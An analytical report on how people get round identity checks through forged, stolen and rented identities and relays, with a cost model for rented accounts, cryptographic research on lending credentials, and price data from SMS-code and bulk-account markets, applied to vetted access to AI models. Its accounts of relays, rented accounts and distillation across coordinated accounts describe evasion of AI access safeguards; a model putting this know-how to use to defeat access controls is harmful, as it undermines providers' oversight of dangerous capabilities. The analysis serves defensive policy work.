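# Rented identities and proxy accounts: what evasion of identity checks elsewhere predicts for controls on AI models

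## What an identity check establishes and how people get around it

Identity rental is letting another person use one's own verified identity or account, usually for money. It occurs wherever a company or government makes a service depend on who the customer is. People rent out bank accounts, phone lines registered in their names, crypto exchange accounts and delivery app logins. An identity check, usually abbreviated KYC for "know your customer", is the provider's procedure for establishing who a customer is. It can be anything from a code sent to a phone to a passport with a live selfie. KYC began in finance as a measure against money laundering and terrorist financing, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is among the works that propose extending it to the cloud computing that companies use to train AI models.

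Some AI companies now check the users of finished models as well. Anthropic asks some users for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie (Anthropic, *Identity verification on Claude*). OpenAI gives only approved users access to a security research model it announced in August 2026 (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). Schemes that give approved people or organisations a model with fewer restrictions are called vetted-access programmes. Published proposals would go further. For example, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would leave the weakest systems open to anonymous use and keep the strongest for vetted organisations, with full identity records and logs. All these controls make access to dangerous capabilities depend on who the user is, but people can rent identities, a problem that banks and phone companies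 have had for much longer.

### What a provider learns at enrolment

Most identity checks take place when the customer opens an account. The cheapest ones establish little. A code sent to a phone shows that the applicant can read messages to that number at that moment, and a payment card shows that a bank will honour the charge. A document adds a name and a date of birth. A selfie ties the document to a face, and a liveness check tests whether a living person, rather than a photo, mask or generated video, is in front of the camera. For professional access, a provider may also want proof of who employs the applicant. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI capabilities, suggests verifying the organisation's legal status, assessing its internal controls and running background checks on particular staff.

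The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divide enrolment into steps. The provider first determines that the claimed identity belongs to one unique person. It then confirms that the documents are genuine and that the details agree with authoritative records. Last, it confirms that the applicant is the person the documents were issued to. It opens an account only after these checks, and attaches a way to log in, such as a password, a device or a cryptographic key. At the strictest of NIST's three levels, the applicant must attend a supervised on-site session, where a trained agent oversees the collection of a biometric sample such as a fingerprint or face image.

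The identity check happens once, at enrolment. After that the provider relies on logins, which are much weaker evidence. A login shows only that the person using the account controls the secrets attached to it. The volume on logins in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) recommends that a user log in afresh at least every 30 days at the lowest level of assurance and every 24 hours at the middle one, but each new login tests possession of the same secrets. The highest level requires a key that nobody can copy off its device, which protects well against thieves but not against an owner who gives the device away. NIST says its protections are "not intended to protect against willful disclosure of credential secrets by a subscriber", and that in most cases very few technical controls can detect or prevent such sharing.

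The provider knows who enrolled but not who is using the account. A repeat check, done after enrolment to see whether the enrolled person is still the user, reduces this uncertainty. How much it does so depends on whether the owner is still available to pass it.

An identity check does not establish a person's purpose. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for how AI models handle dangerous biology questions, lists credential sharing and the difficulty of verifying intent as well as identity among the obstacles to giving verified researchers wider access. A biologist who enrols honestly and then does harm has not evaded any check. Identity rental is a different problem, which would remain even if a provider knew the intentions of everyone who enrolled.

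### Four ways round a check

A forged identity either belongs to no real person or puts a real person's details on a fabricated document. Both the document and the face look genuine to the provider. It defends against forgery with the familiar identity checks, which inspect the document's security features, compare its details with official records, and test whether a live person is in front of the camera.

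A stolen identity belongs to a real person who has not agreed to its use. Checking the details against official records won't reveal the theft, because the details are true. Comparing the document with the face of the person presenting it should. NIST also has providers send a notice of enrolment to a confirmed address, so that the victim has some chance of finding out.

A rented identity is a real person's identity, used with that person's cooperation. The person who rents it out is the lender. Often a broker recruits lenders and sells their verified accounts to users. In finance the result is a mule account, which one person opens and another uses to move money. Criminals steer victims' payments into such accounts to keep their own names out of the records, according to a public alert from FDIC OIG, the watchdog of the US agency that insures bank deposits. The provider sees nothing wrong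 with the enrolment, because the passport is genuine, the living face in front of the camera matches it, and the notice of enrolment goes to someone who is expecting it.

The remaining way around an identity check is to use a relay, which lets people use an AI model without an account of their own. A relay is a server that passes many customers' requests to the model through accounts it controls, so the provider sees only the relay. In China, where relays have grown into a trade, people call them "transfer stations", according to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes account suppliers, relay operators and resellers who mostly never deal with each other directly. A relay operator still has to get accounts by forgery, theft, rental or ordinary sign-up. The relay therefore mainly spreads a few identities over many users, who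 no longer have to pass a check themselves.

| Way round | Who consents | What the provider sees | Defence that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged identity | Nobody; the identity is invented or altered | A document and face that look genuine | Document inspection, official records, liveness check |
| Stolen identity | The user only; the owner does not know | True details, presented by the wrong person | Face comparison, liveness check, notice to the owner |
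| Rented identity | The lender, with more or less understanding | A genuine document and a matching live face | Repeat checks, limits on accounts per person, monitoring of use, penalties for lending |
| Relay | The relay's operator; the people behind its accounts may or may not | The relay's accounts and server, never the user | Monitoring of use across accounts, closing accounts |

Better forgery detection does not stop a real person who willingly takes the check for someone else. The statistics that verification companies publish are about forgery. Persona (2026), the company that runs Anthropic's checks, analysed just over 27 million selfies that had failed its liveness checks for fraud-related reasons in early 2026. In 86.2% of them, the attacker had put something in front of the camera, such as a mask, a sheet of paper or another screen, which is known as a presentation attack. In the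 rest, known as injection attacks, the attacker had replaced the camera's stream with other footage. Fewer than a quarter involved AI-generated content. These figures cover only failed checks and count every retry separately. A lender who uses their own passport and face passes the check and never enters the sample, so the figures cannot show how common rental is.

Some people sell their identity documents and face images but don't take the identity check themselves. The verification firm iProov found a group buying such genuine material from its owners, according to TechRadar's *Dark Web cybercriminals are buying up ID to bypass KYC methods*. Technically, this is closer to theft than to rental, because the buyer must still present an absent person's face, and a liveness check has a fair chance of detecting that. If the owner takes the check in person, the software has nothing fake to detect,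 because the face is live and matches the documents.

NIST's own list of threats to enrolment also omits applicants who knowingly rent out their identities. It includes automated sign-ups, falsified documents, invented identities, identity theft, false claims, injected video and social engineering. Social engineering is the closest to rental, but there an attacker persuades a legitimate applicant to complete the check "under false pretenses". At the strictest level, NIST requires staff to learn the signs of manipulation and coercion, which may protect frightened or deceived applicants but does little to detect willing ones.

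It is unclear how many people who lend their identities understand what they are agreeing to. *Money Mules*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, distinguishes people who believe they are helping an employer or a romantic partner, people who ignore warning signs, and people who know exactly what they are part of. It also describes mules who start out unwitting but keep opening accounts after their bank has warned them. Coco Tang, a product architect at Persona, says many of the real faces in injected videos belong to people who were tricked or who "get paid but don't fully understand what's happening". Even this limited consent is enough to get through a check, but how much the lender understands affects which remedy will work. A warning may stop a deceived lender, while a knowing one has to expect a penalty or fear losing something.

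Providers still have some defences against rental. A broker who takes many lenders through the same check may leave traces that no single lender would, and Persona recommends looking across all applicants for users with links to known fraud or with similar images. Limiting the number of accounts per person also helps, because it forces a broker to keep finding new people. Since these defences depend on volume, they work better against brokers than against one person who borrows a cousin's account.

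### Three purposes of a check

Whether rental defeats a check depends on what the provider wanted the check to do. The provider may want to keep certain people out, make access more expensive for them, or have someone to question afterwards. Most providers want some of each but do not state how much weight they give each aim, which makes it hard to tell whether a check has worked.

Keeping people out is the most demanding aim. If one user with one account could do serious harm, a check that stops nine attempts in ten still fails when the tenth gets through. Rental defeats this aim completely for anyone who can find a lender. The proposals that take the problem most seriously control where the model is used instead of checking identity at enrolment. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that access to higher-risk models might be limited to secured terminals inside controlled facilities. A stranger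 is much easier to notice at such a terminal than behind a login, but hardly anyone can use the model under this arrangement.

Checks that fail to exclude anybody may still achieve the more modest aim of raising costs. NIST designed its lowest level of enrolment largely to limit attacks that scale, such as automated sign-ups by the thousand. Qian argues that blocking access rarely stops determined users but raises their costs, which creates a market for people who can lower them. How much cost remains depends on the price of an account, the number of accounts a user needs and the account life, meaning the time between an account's first use by someone other than its owner and its closure. A bulk user, who needs many accounts for a long time, pays again each time the provider closes one, while a one-time user, who needs one account for a short task, pays only once even if the account closes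 the next day. A check can therefore be a real burden on a company copying a model's outputs at scale but barely affect a person with a single dangerous question.

Identity checks also support accountability. NIST gives the example of changing the rate at which a dam releases water, where the operator needs to know whom to ask about the change. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, identity checks combined with logs would make access to computing power "traceable, auditable, and revocable". Renting accounts weakens all three properties without eliminating them. The trace leads to the lender, the log records the requests correctly but under the wrong name, and the provider can close the account but the user can rent another.

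Even so, a lender is a real person whom investigators can find, and who may remember a broker, a payment or a message. A forged identity gives them no such person, and a stolen one leads only to its victim. A relay leads to its operator, who may live in another country and may not have kept records of who sent each request. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, describes a lighter arrangement than full KYC in which the platform verifies each customer and keeps request logs linked to that customer. When the customer is a relay, the logs link requests to the relay but not to the people who sent them through it.

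### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of study provide evidence on how identity checks work in practice, but each covers some purposes of the checks and almost entirely omits others.

Advertised prices for verified accounts are evidence of what access costs, but an advertisement can be a swindle, and even a test purchase shows only that the account worked that day. Controlled tests of document and face checks measure how well the checks keep people out under known conditions. These tests mostly use fakes, so a system can score very well and still let through anyone who willingly lends a real identity. Comparisons of the periods before and after a government tightened its rules come closest to measuring the effect on the harm itself, but other things change in the same months, and offenders may move to a different service.

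Operating records from identity systems and delivery apps that have dealt with rented accounts can show how rental develops over time and what happens when a provider adds repeat checks. They count only the cases the operator detected, so a rise in the count may mean more rental or better detection. Court files, surveys and interviews are the best source on who lends an identity and what they thought they were doing, which also determines whether a lender can lead investigators to anyone else. But court files over-represent people who got caught, and people in surveys have reasons to understate what they knew.

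Reports about AI models are the most direct evidence, but also the most limited. The trade in accounts is young, companies choose what to publish, and much of the other evidence comes from sellers' advertisements and informal conversations. Reported cases also lean towards bulk users. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes prompts that look harmless individually and are recognizable as an attack only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Someone who uses a rented account once doesn't produce that pattern, so a lack of reported one-time cases is weak evidence that they don't happen.

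## Theory: why identities can be lent and what sets the price

A rental takes place when a user will pay more than the lender and the broker need to receive. A simple cost model divides the amount they need into parts, and most defences against rental raise one of those parts. The dollar figures in the examples are illustrations, not market prices.

### What a lender has to receive

Let r be the lender's fee. Someone who lends an identity runs a chance q of a penalty that would cost them S, such as a fine, a closed bank account or a criminal record. The lender also gives up v, which stands for everything that lending costs even if nobody finds out. It includes the time spent on enrolment, the lost use of the account, the danger that the user will misuse it at the lender's expense, and whatever unease the lender feels. A lender who weighs all this agrees only if

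r ≥ qS + v

Suppose that one lender in 1,000 suffers a $5,000 penalty and that lending costs every lender $15 in other ways. The expected penalty is $5, so the lowest acceptable fee is $20. Doubling either the penalty or the chance of detection adds only $5 to the fee, so severe penalties do little while detection stays this rare.

The fee depends on what the lender believes these values are. A person who thinks they are helping an employer puts q near zero and may ask for very little, so a convincing warning can raise the fee without any change in enforcement. A $5,000 penalty also has less force on someone with no savings to lose. The value of v varies a great deal, and a person who never wanted an account with a service gives up almost nothing by lending one. Brokers can start with the people who ask least, so the fee rises as they need more lenders. The formula also assumes that lenders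 care only about averages, but someone who dreads a small chance of prison will ask for more than qS.

### From the fee to the cost of continued access

The broker has costs too. Let m be the broker's costs and profit margin for each attempt to open an account, and let f be the share of attempts that fail. One working account then takes 1/(1 − f) attempts on average, and its price is

C = (r + m)/(1 − f)

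With $20 for the lender, $20 for the broker and one attempt in five failing, the price is $40/0.8, or $50. This assumes that the lender collects the fee even when the attempt fails. If the broker pays the lender only for successful attempts, the price falls to $45. A stricter check raises the failure rate f, and the price climbs slowly at first and then steeply, reaching $80 when half of all attempts fail and $400 when nine in ten do. But rental tends to keep f low because the lender's document and face are genuine.

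Accounts also have to last. Suppose the provider closes any given account with a constant chance h each day, and the user replaces it at once. Over T days the user expects hT closures, and so needs 1 + hT accounts, including the one they started with. The expected cost is

C(1 + hT)

If an account costs $50 and has a one-in-ten chance of closure each day (h = 0.1), it lasts 1/h, or ten days, on average. A user who needs access for 30 days can therefore expect three closures and will need about four accounts, for a total of $200.

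| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Fee the lender receives | $20 |
| q | Chance that the lender suffers a penalty | 0.001 |
| S | Cost of that penalty to the lender | $5,000 |
| v | Everything else the lender gives up | $15 |
| m | Broker's costs and margin per attempt | $20 |
| f | Share of attempts that fail | 0.2 |
| C | Price of one working account | $50 |
| h | Chance that the provider closes an account on a given day | 0.1 |
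| T | Days for which the user needs access | 30 |

If the provider doubles h to 0.2, the expected bill rises from $200 to $350 for the 30-day user, but only from $55 to $60 for someone who needs a single day. An increase in C raises both bills in the same proportion.

Treating h as constant is a simplification. Providers may look hardest at new accounts or at busy ones, and if they focus on busy ones, a heavy user faces a higher chance of closure than a light one. The formula also assumes that replacements are always available at the same price and that sellers deliver what they sold. If sellers often cheat a buyer, the buyer can treat the cheating as a higher f.

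The assumption that matters most is that closures are independent. If they are, a user who runs ten accounts at a time for 30 days expects to pay ten times $200, or $2,000. But if the accounts share some trace, the provider may close all ten when it detects one. The chance that it detects at least one of n accounts on a given day is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ, or about 0.65 for ten accounts. The user then expects to lose the whole pool between 19 and 20 times in the month, at $500 each time, for a total cost of about $10,270. A user with one account still expects to pay $200.

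Linked closures don't always cost this much. If each account still has a one in ten chance of being closed and the closures merely fall on the same day, the average bill remains $2,000. But the user loses all access at once and has to find ten lenders in a hurry or pay for spares in advance. Linking therefore hurts the user most when it exposes accounts that the provider would otherwise have missed. This also gives operators a reason to keep their accounts from looking related, and the effort adds to m.

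### Why a person is needed for each account

This arithmetic matters only if users can't invent identities for free. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one participant in a network poses as many. For example, storing copies of a file on several computers adds no safety if one attacker controls all the computers. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed how hard this is to prevent when nobody vouches for participants' identities.

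In Douceur's model, participants know each other only through messages. They can test whether two identities belong to different participants by setting a task that one participant could not do alone, such as solving two computational puzzles within a time limit. But an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as 50 participants. If the puzzles are set at different times, the attacker can solve them one after another and pass as any number of participants.

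Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers does not help much. If five members must vouch for each newcomer, five colluding members can admit as many false identities as they like. Even one weak attacker can get 20 identities accepted among 100 honest members if those members check identities at different times, because the attacker can present a different identity to each group of five. Douceur concluded that without a central authority Sybil attacks are always possible, except where participants have nearly equal resources and coordinate their checks across the whole system, neither of which is true of large networks.

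This is a good argument for identity documents, since a state that issues passports is such an authority, but a weaker one for what the documents achieve once issued. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offered no way to ensure that each person gets exactly one identity, and that in practice someone has to do this by hand or in person. Even a perfect method would not prevent rental. Ten people with genuine passports would satisfy the authority, and one user could still direct all ten accounts. The crypto network Idena made its members take tests at the same time, but its keys still ended up "rented to puppeteers", according to *Clear Human Web* (2026).

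With a well-run authority, the number of false identities an attacker can get depends on money instead of computing power, which sets the limit in Douceur's puzzles. If each account costs C, a budget of B buys about B/C accounts. This relation holds as long as the service limits how many accounts each person can open. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a way to prove online that one is a real person without giving a name. It predicts that if a service lets one credential open any number of accounts, "authentication farms" will appear, where people verify themselves and then hand the accounts to AI-powered users.

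### Credentials that are costly to lend

Some cryptographers working on anonymous credentials have tried to discourage lending by raising v. These credentials let someone prove a fact, such as club membership, without giving a name or letting anyone link one use to the next. Lending is a particular worry with them because an organisation that cannot link two uses cannot notice that different people made them.

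The older remedy was to tie the credential to a valuable secret from outside the system, such as the key to the owner's bank account, so that lending the credential also handed over the key. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, in *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (2001), objected that such a key "does not always exist" and proposed all-or-nothing sharing instead. In their scheme, the owner's secrets encrypt one another in a circle, so a friend who borrows one credential for one use can recover all the rest and take over the owner's whole identity in the system.

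In the cost model, the owner now has to consider the chance that the borrower will abuse the owner's other credentials. If those credentials are worth $2,000 and the owner puts the chance of abuse at 5%, v rises by $100. This raises the fee from $20 to $120 and the price of a working account from $50 to $175. The increase is smaller when the owner trusts the borrower, so the scheme deters lending to strangers more than lending to relatives.

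The scheme rests on two assumptions. The first is that the owner has something in the system worth protecting, but someone who enrolled only because a broker offered money has a single credential and nothing else to lose. The second is that the owner can't lend the credential without giving away the secret, which secure hardware has made doubtful.

### Renting limited use of a key

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor where the machine's owner cannot read or change what happens. It can prove to someone elsewhere which program it is running. People usually use it to protect data on someone else's computer, but it can also hold a secret for two people who don't trust each other.

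Puddu, Lain and colleagues (2019), in *TEEvil*, used this to study what they called identity lease, in which people rent out their online accounts within limits they set. They argued that a large market would need three properties. Fairness guarantees the renter the agreed use and the owner the money. Indistinguishability means that the service cannot tell the renter's actions from the owner's. Plausible deniability means that both can deny having taken part. Each lowers a term in the cost model. If the service cannot see the rental, q and h fall, and deniability lowers q further. An owner who permits only harmless actions gives up less, which lowers v. Hardware that enforces the bargain also replaces a human middleman, whose margin is part of m and whom the authorities could press for names.

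Puddu and colleagues built a prototype and used it to lease out a Reddit account, hoping to prompt defences before such markets appeared. Their design requires people to trust the processor's maker instead of a middleman, and its guarantees fail if someone compromises the hardware.

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, extended the idea to cryptocurrency, where most systems are built on the assumption that one person or organisation controls each private key. They built a wallet that breaks this assumption. Its hardware creates the key and never reveals it, even to the owner, and a program controls who may use the key and for what. The owner can therefore rent out the use of soulbound tokens, which were made impossible to transfer so that they could serve as personal credentials, without moving them.

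The same arrangement also defeats all-or-nothing sharing. The borrower gets one use of one credential and never sees the secret that would unlock the lender's other credentials, so the extra $100 in the example no longer applies. But the arrangement works only for checks that rely on a key or a password. If a provider asks for a live selfie, the lender still has to take it, because the processor can't.

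*Liquefaction* points to a countermeasure called Complete Knowledge. An ordinary cryptographic proof that someone knows a secret shows only that the responder can use it, and the responder could be a sealed chip or several parties who each hold a fragment. A proof of complete knowledge is meant to show that some party has unrestricted access to the secret in readable form.

*SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) explains a method that two earlier research groups arrived at. The prover has to run a scrambling function, known as a hash, on a huge number of inputs. The method assumes that sealed hardware or a group of cooperating parties could process only a fraction of these inputs while keeping them hidden. Somebody must therefore have seen the rest openly, and those inputs are enough to work out the secret. So many hashes are a heavy burden on honest users, for whom the earlier groups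 suggested old Bitcoin mining machines. *SPoCK* instead makes the prover compute the hashes one after another. Parties who hold fragments of the secret then have to exchange messages at each step, which slows them enough that far fewer hashes are needed. D'Antona and colleagues hope this would let honest users manage with standard hardware, and they offer a variant that needs a lot of memory as better protection against sealed processors.

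Complete Knowledge prevents only bargains in which the owner has to give up control of the key. A vote buyer, for instance, wants to be sure that the seller cannot use the same key to vote differently, and a seller who provably holds the key cannot give that assurance. But a renter who only wants to use a service for an afternoon may not care whether the owner keeps a copy. The owner can prove complete knowledge and still rent out access, either by placing a second copy of the key in sealed hardware and renting out limited use of it, or by telling the renter the key.

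### Acting on someone else's orders

Suppose a provider could tie a key perfectly to one living person, so that it worked only when that person held it and showed their face. The lender could still sit at the keyboard, type what the user sent and pass back the result. The provider would see the right person throughout, but the user would be deciding what to do, and a cryptographic proof doesn't record who made that decision.

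*zk-X509* (2026) describes a way for holders of government-backed certificates to register crypto wallets without revealing their names. It includes a proof that nobody can register with another person's certificate, but the proof assumes that the certificate's holder does not cooperate, and the definition covers "*involuntary* transfer only". A holder can defeat the guarantee by sharing the key, or by keeping it and signing the necessary messages for someone else. The paper calls this a fundamental limitation of all credential systems.

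Because owners can lend devices too, some researchers want to tie the credential to the holder's appearance. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) mentions proposals to add a photo of the holder to a hardware token, or to build a biometric template into the credential. Newer designs repeat the face check when the person uses the credential. According to *BioBind* (2026), draft specifications for World ID, which enrols people by scanning their irises, would bind the result of this check to both the credential and the service's specific request.

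A repeat check of this kind ends the cheapest form of rental, in which the lender enrols once and does nothing more. The lender now has to be present for each check, and the fee has to cover that time. Suppose each check takes a minute and lenders accept $6 an hour. A check once a day for 30 days adds $3 to the fee. A check before every request adds $100 for someone who makes 1,000 requests and ten cents for someone who makes one. Frequent checks therefore make renting expensive for heavy users, but they also take up honest customers' time.

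A lender who attends and types the requests also knows what they were, which the arithmetic leaves out. That may frighten some lenders off or raise what they charge, and it makes the lender a better witness for investigators than someone who sold a login and forgot about it.

### Does the mule bottleneck carry over?

The cost model treats verified accounts as the scarce resource. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) found that online bank thieves had far more stolen passwords than they could use, because they lacked people willing to move the money. Their argument begins with a US rule that limits a consumer's loss from a fraudulent electronic transfer to $50. Most banks refund everything. If a password were enough to send money untraceably and irreversibly, any customer could send their own savings to a hidden account,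 report a theft and collect the refund. Banks could not afford to guarantee refunds if this were possible. They must therefore be able to reverse transfers that need only a password, so a thief who has only the password can see the money but not keep it.

The thief solves this with a mule, who accepts a reversible transfer and sends on an irreversible one. In the paper's example, $9,000 goes from the victim to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes $9,000 back from the mule, which leaves the thief $8,100 up and the mule $8,100 down. A mule who expected this would have to keep all $9,000 to break even, leaving nothing for the thief. The trade therefore depends on mules who misjudge the risk, or who have so little in the account that the loss falls on the bank.

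Stolen passwords are therefore cheap, while mules are scarce. Florêncio and Herley cite an estimate by the technology company Cisco that stolen credentials outnumbered available mule capacity by as much as 10,000 to 1. One network of infected computers yielded 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, or about 300,000 a year, and would have needed about as many mules if each handled a single transfer. Sellers also offered stolen accounts for no more than about 5% of the money in them, which would make little sense if emptying an account were easy. Florêncio and Herley had already argued in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) that the bottleneck was recruiting mules, not stealing credentials. If so, making passwords harder to steal might not reduce the harm at all.

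The evidence for the exact ratio is thin. Cisco's number is a company's estimate, and the prices come from advertisements that nobody had seen lead to a sale, as the authors stress. Asking prices still work as a ceiling, because buyers rarely pay more. The reasoning about refunds is stronger because it needs no market data, but it concerns US consumers' bank accounts, and the authors don't claim that it applies elsewhere.

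The argument about bank theft only partly applies to a service that supplies information, such as an AI model. A thief needs a mule because a bank can reverse a transfer days later. A provider cannot take back an answer that the user has read, so no mule is needed. A stolen login is then enough by itself, and rented accounts have to compete with stolen ones. A stolen account may be closed sooner, because its owner may notice, but that hardly matters for a short task. Better protection of logins would remove a real source of access to these services, even though it might have achieved nothing against bank theft.

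Lenders also risk less, because the mule in the example loses $8,100, whereas someone who lends an account with an information service may lose only the account. S and v are therefore probably both smaller, which makes willing lenders easier to find and deception less necessary. Each lender can also be used for longer. A lent account can answer requests until the provider closes it, whereas most money mules handle a single transfer, according to the journalist Brian Krebs, who says he has interviewed more than 150 of them.

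The need for replacements does carry over. Banks quickly freeze accounts that receive fraudulent transfers, and Florêncio and Herley note that a thief who gets five transfers through each account before it freezes needs a fifth as many accounts as stolen passwords. In the cost model, too, the longer accounts last, the fewer replacements are needed. A provider that closes accounts quickly can therefore make people the scarce input again for anyone who needs access at scale, provided that stolen accounts are also hard to get. Quick closure does not constrain someone who needs only one answer. Florêncio and Herley touch on a similar case in their closing remarks, where they call it good news that hackers have turned from sport to profit, because getting away with money is much harder than "simply smashing things up".

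## What verified accounts cost: price records and test purchases

The cost model needs the price of a working account. Anyone can collect asking prices from sellers' advertisements, and a few research teams have bought accounts in bulk to see whether they worked and how long they lasted. The best records are for phone checks, which a buyer can get past for between a few cents and a few dollars. Accounts that have passed a full identity check often sell for hundreds of dollars, but the evidence for those prices is much weaker.

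### The price of a phone code

Vendors sell the verification codes that online services text to new customers. They receive the codes on thousands of SIM cards, or on virtual numbers that need no card. The vendor usually controls the numbers, so nobody has to lend one. Even so, this is the best-documented market for getting around a check, and its prices show how much it costs to pass one of the weakest.

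The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index has tracked the market since 2024. Its researchers published a year of results in the journal *Science* in December 2025, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the main figures. The team found 17 vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. From these it picked vendors whose prices and stock a script could read freely and whose codes were of similar quality, according to the index's *Methodology*. The index uses data from four vendors at a time. The script records a price and a stock level for each platform in each country. At launch the index covered 546 platforms, including online banks, crypto exchanges and OpenAI, in 198 countries and territories.

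The index weights each price by the number of codes on offer. If one vendor lists a million codes at 5 cents and another lists 10,000 at $1, the average is about 6 cents, even if most buyers choose the more expensive vendor because its codes work. The averages therefore reflect the prices of codes in stock, which may differ from the prices people pay.

In the year to July 2025, the average verification code cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. *How much does an army of bots cost?* (The Star, 2025) lists Turkey as the third most expensive country, at $2.54. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, says that good codes come from physical SIM cards because many platforms now block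 virtual numbers.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between countries that differ in many other ways. The comparison also can't separate the effect of an ID rule from that of an expensive SIM card, since the team cites both for the same two countries. Tracking one country's price before and after it changes its rules would be a better test, and the team hopes to use the index this way to follow the UK's 2025 ban on SIM farms.

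Prices also vary widely between platforms. Worldwide, a code for Shopify or the dating app Grindr cost $0.08 on average, one for X or Instagram $0.10 and one for Amazon $0.12, but a Telegram code cost $0.89 and a WhatsApp code $1.02. One SIM card can supply codes for hundreds of platforms, including all of these. Dek says vendors recover the cost of the card by selling codes for the platforms in highest demand and profit from the rest. A code's price therefore depends partly on what buyers will pay, which makes it a poor measure of what the vendor spent to get past the platform's check.

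Jon Roozenbeek, the study's other leader, suggested in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) that accounts on messaging apps may cost more because the apps vet new users more strictly. Another likely reason is that WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, which reveal the country. A WhatsApp account meant to look local therefore needs a local number, while someone can register a Facebook account wherever codes are cheapest and still post about American politics without most readers noticing.

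The same difference appeared before elections. The team tracked prices for eight platforms during the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, and showed no link with elections for the other six. The team suspects that influence campaigns were buying, which fits the pattern well, but price data can't identify the buyers. The extra cost was small. At worldwide average prices, it was about 11 cents per Telegram code and 15 cents per WhatsApp code, or about $1,100 and $1,500 for an order of 10,000.

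When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%, mostly because of the difference between virtual and physical SIM cards. A buyer who also had to pay for failures would spend nearly five times the listed price per working code with the first vendor, and about a tenth more than the listed price with the second. A platform can still close an account after accepting the code. WhatsApp told reporters that it screens users with "technical and behavioral signals" besides the phone number.

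### Buying Twitter accounts

Researchers have to buy accounts to find out what happens to them after the sale. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013, with Twitter's permission. They bought again every two weeks from merchants they had found reliable. At the time, Twitter did not ask new users for an identity document or a phone number. Merchants had to supply an email address and sometimes solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups, and they used software to create accounts by the thousand.

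The accounts cost between 1 and 20 cents each, with a median of 4 cents. Merchants delivered 70% of orders within a day and 90% within three days. Individual merchants rarely raised their prices, and never by more than 3 cents.

Most orders arrived, but some merchants cheated. Eight tried to pass off a total of 3,317 duplicates, and one tried to sell the same 1,000 accounts three times. The team left the passwords unchanged after each purchase, so sellers could still log in. Someone logged in to 10% of the accounts, typically within three days of the sale, and 6% of all accounts showed activity suggesting that the merchant had sold them again.

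Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the accounts that stayed idle, mostly because they resembled accounts it had caught sending spam. It suspended 57% of those from sellers on one site for small freelance jobs, who took little care to make their accounts look unrelated, but only 5% of those from merchants with their own web shops. The cost model describes this kind of linked closure, which the better-equipped merchants had learned to avoid.

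Thomas and colleagues then used the purchased accounts to train a detector. Using patterns in names and in how the merchants' software filled in the sign-up form, it flagged several million suspicious accounts registered over the previous year. Twitter suspended an estimated 95% of the accounts that the 27 merchants had registered. The team immediately ordered another 14,067 accounts from the ten merchants with the largest stocks, and 90% were already suspended when they arrived. Two weeks later, the merchants had created new accounts, and the team found that 54% of a further 6,879 were suspended on arrival.

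Asking prices hardly changed during this time. But when only one account in ten worked, a buyer who paid the median 4 cents per account was paying 40 cents for each working one. Two weeks later the figure was about 9 cents. Merchants usually replaced dead accounts for 48 hours after a sale, which would have lowered the cost for buyers whose replacements worked. Even so, the episode shows that an index of asking prices can miss a tenfold rise in the cost of a working account. The team published soon after the two-week test, so the purchases cannot show whether Twitter could have kept the cost high by continually suspending accounts.

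### Google accounts with a phone number attached

For *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues spent ten months buying 4,695 Google accounts that had passed a phone check. They also examined a random sample of 300,000 such accounts that Google had disabled for abuse. Their slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, describe a first batch of 2,217 accounts from seven merchants, which cost between $85 and $500 per thousand, or 8.5 to 50 cents each. All of them worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% within a month.

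Two-thirds of the accounts were lost within a month, but replacing them was inexpensive. If the chance of closure was the same every day, it was about 3.7%. According to the cost model, someone who needed one account for 30 days would then buy an average of 2.1 accounts and spend between 18 cents and $1.06. The upper figure is probably too high, because the team found that price reflected quality, so the most expensive accounts should have needed fewer replacements.

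Prices changed more in this market than in the Twitter one. Over several months the price of Google accounts fell by 30% to 40%, although merchants who charged more than $150 per thousand accounts kept their prices steady. The fall coincided with a surge in accounts registered through free internet phone services, which had removed most of the cost of getting a number. The team also suspected that people in India and Indonesia were receiving verification codes for merchants.

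In January Google blocked some of the internet phone numbers. It limited the others it knew of, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies, to one account each. Prices returned to their earlier level but did not rise above it. When the researchers bought 2,478 more accounts in April, the share registered through the most heavily abused phone company had fallen from 80% to 12%. Some merchants had moved to internet phone services that the researchers had not seen before. This was a single episode with no comparison group, but the timing fits the explanation that Google's restrictions raised prices.

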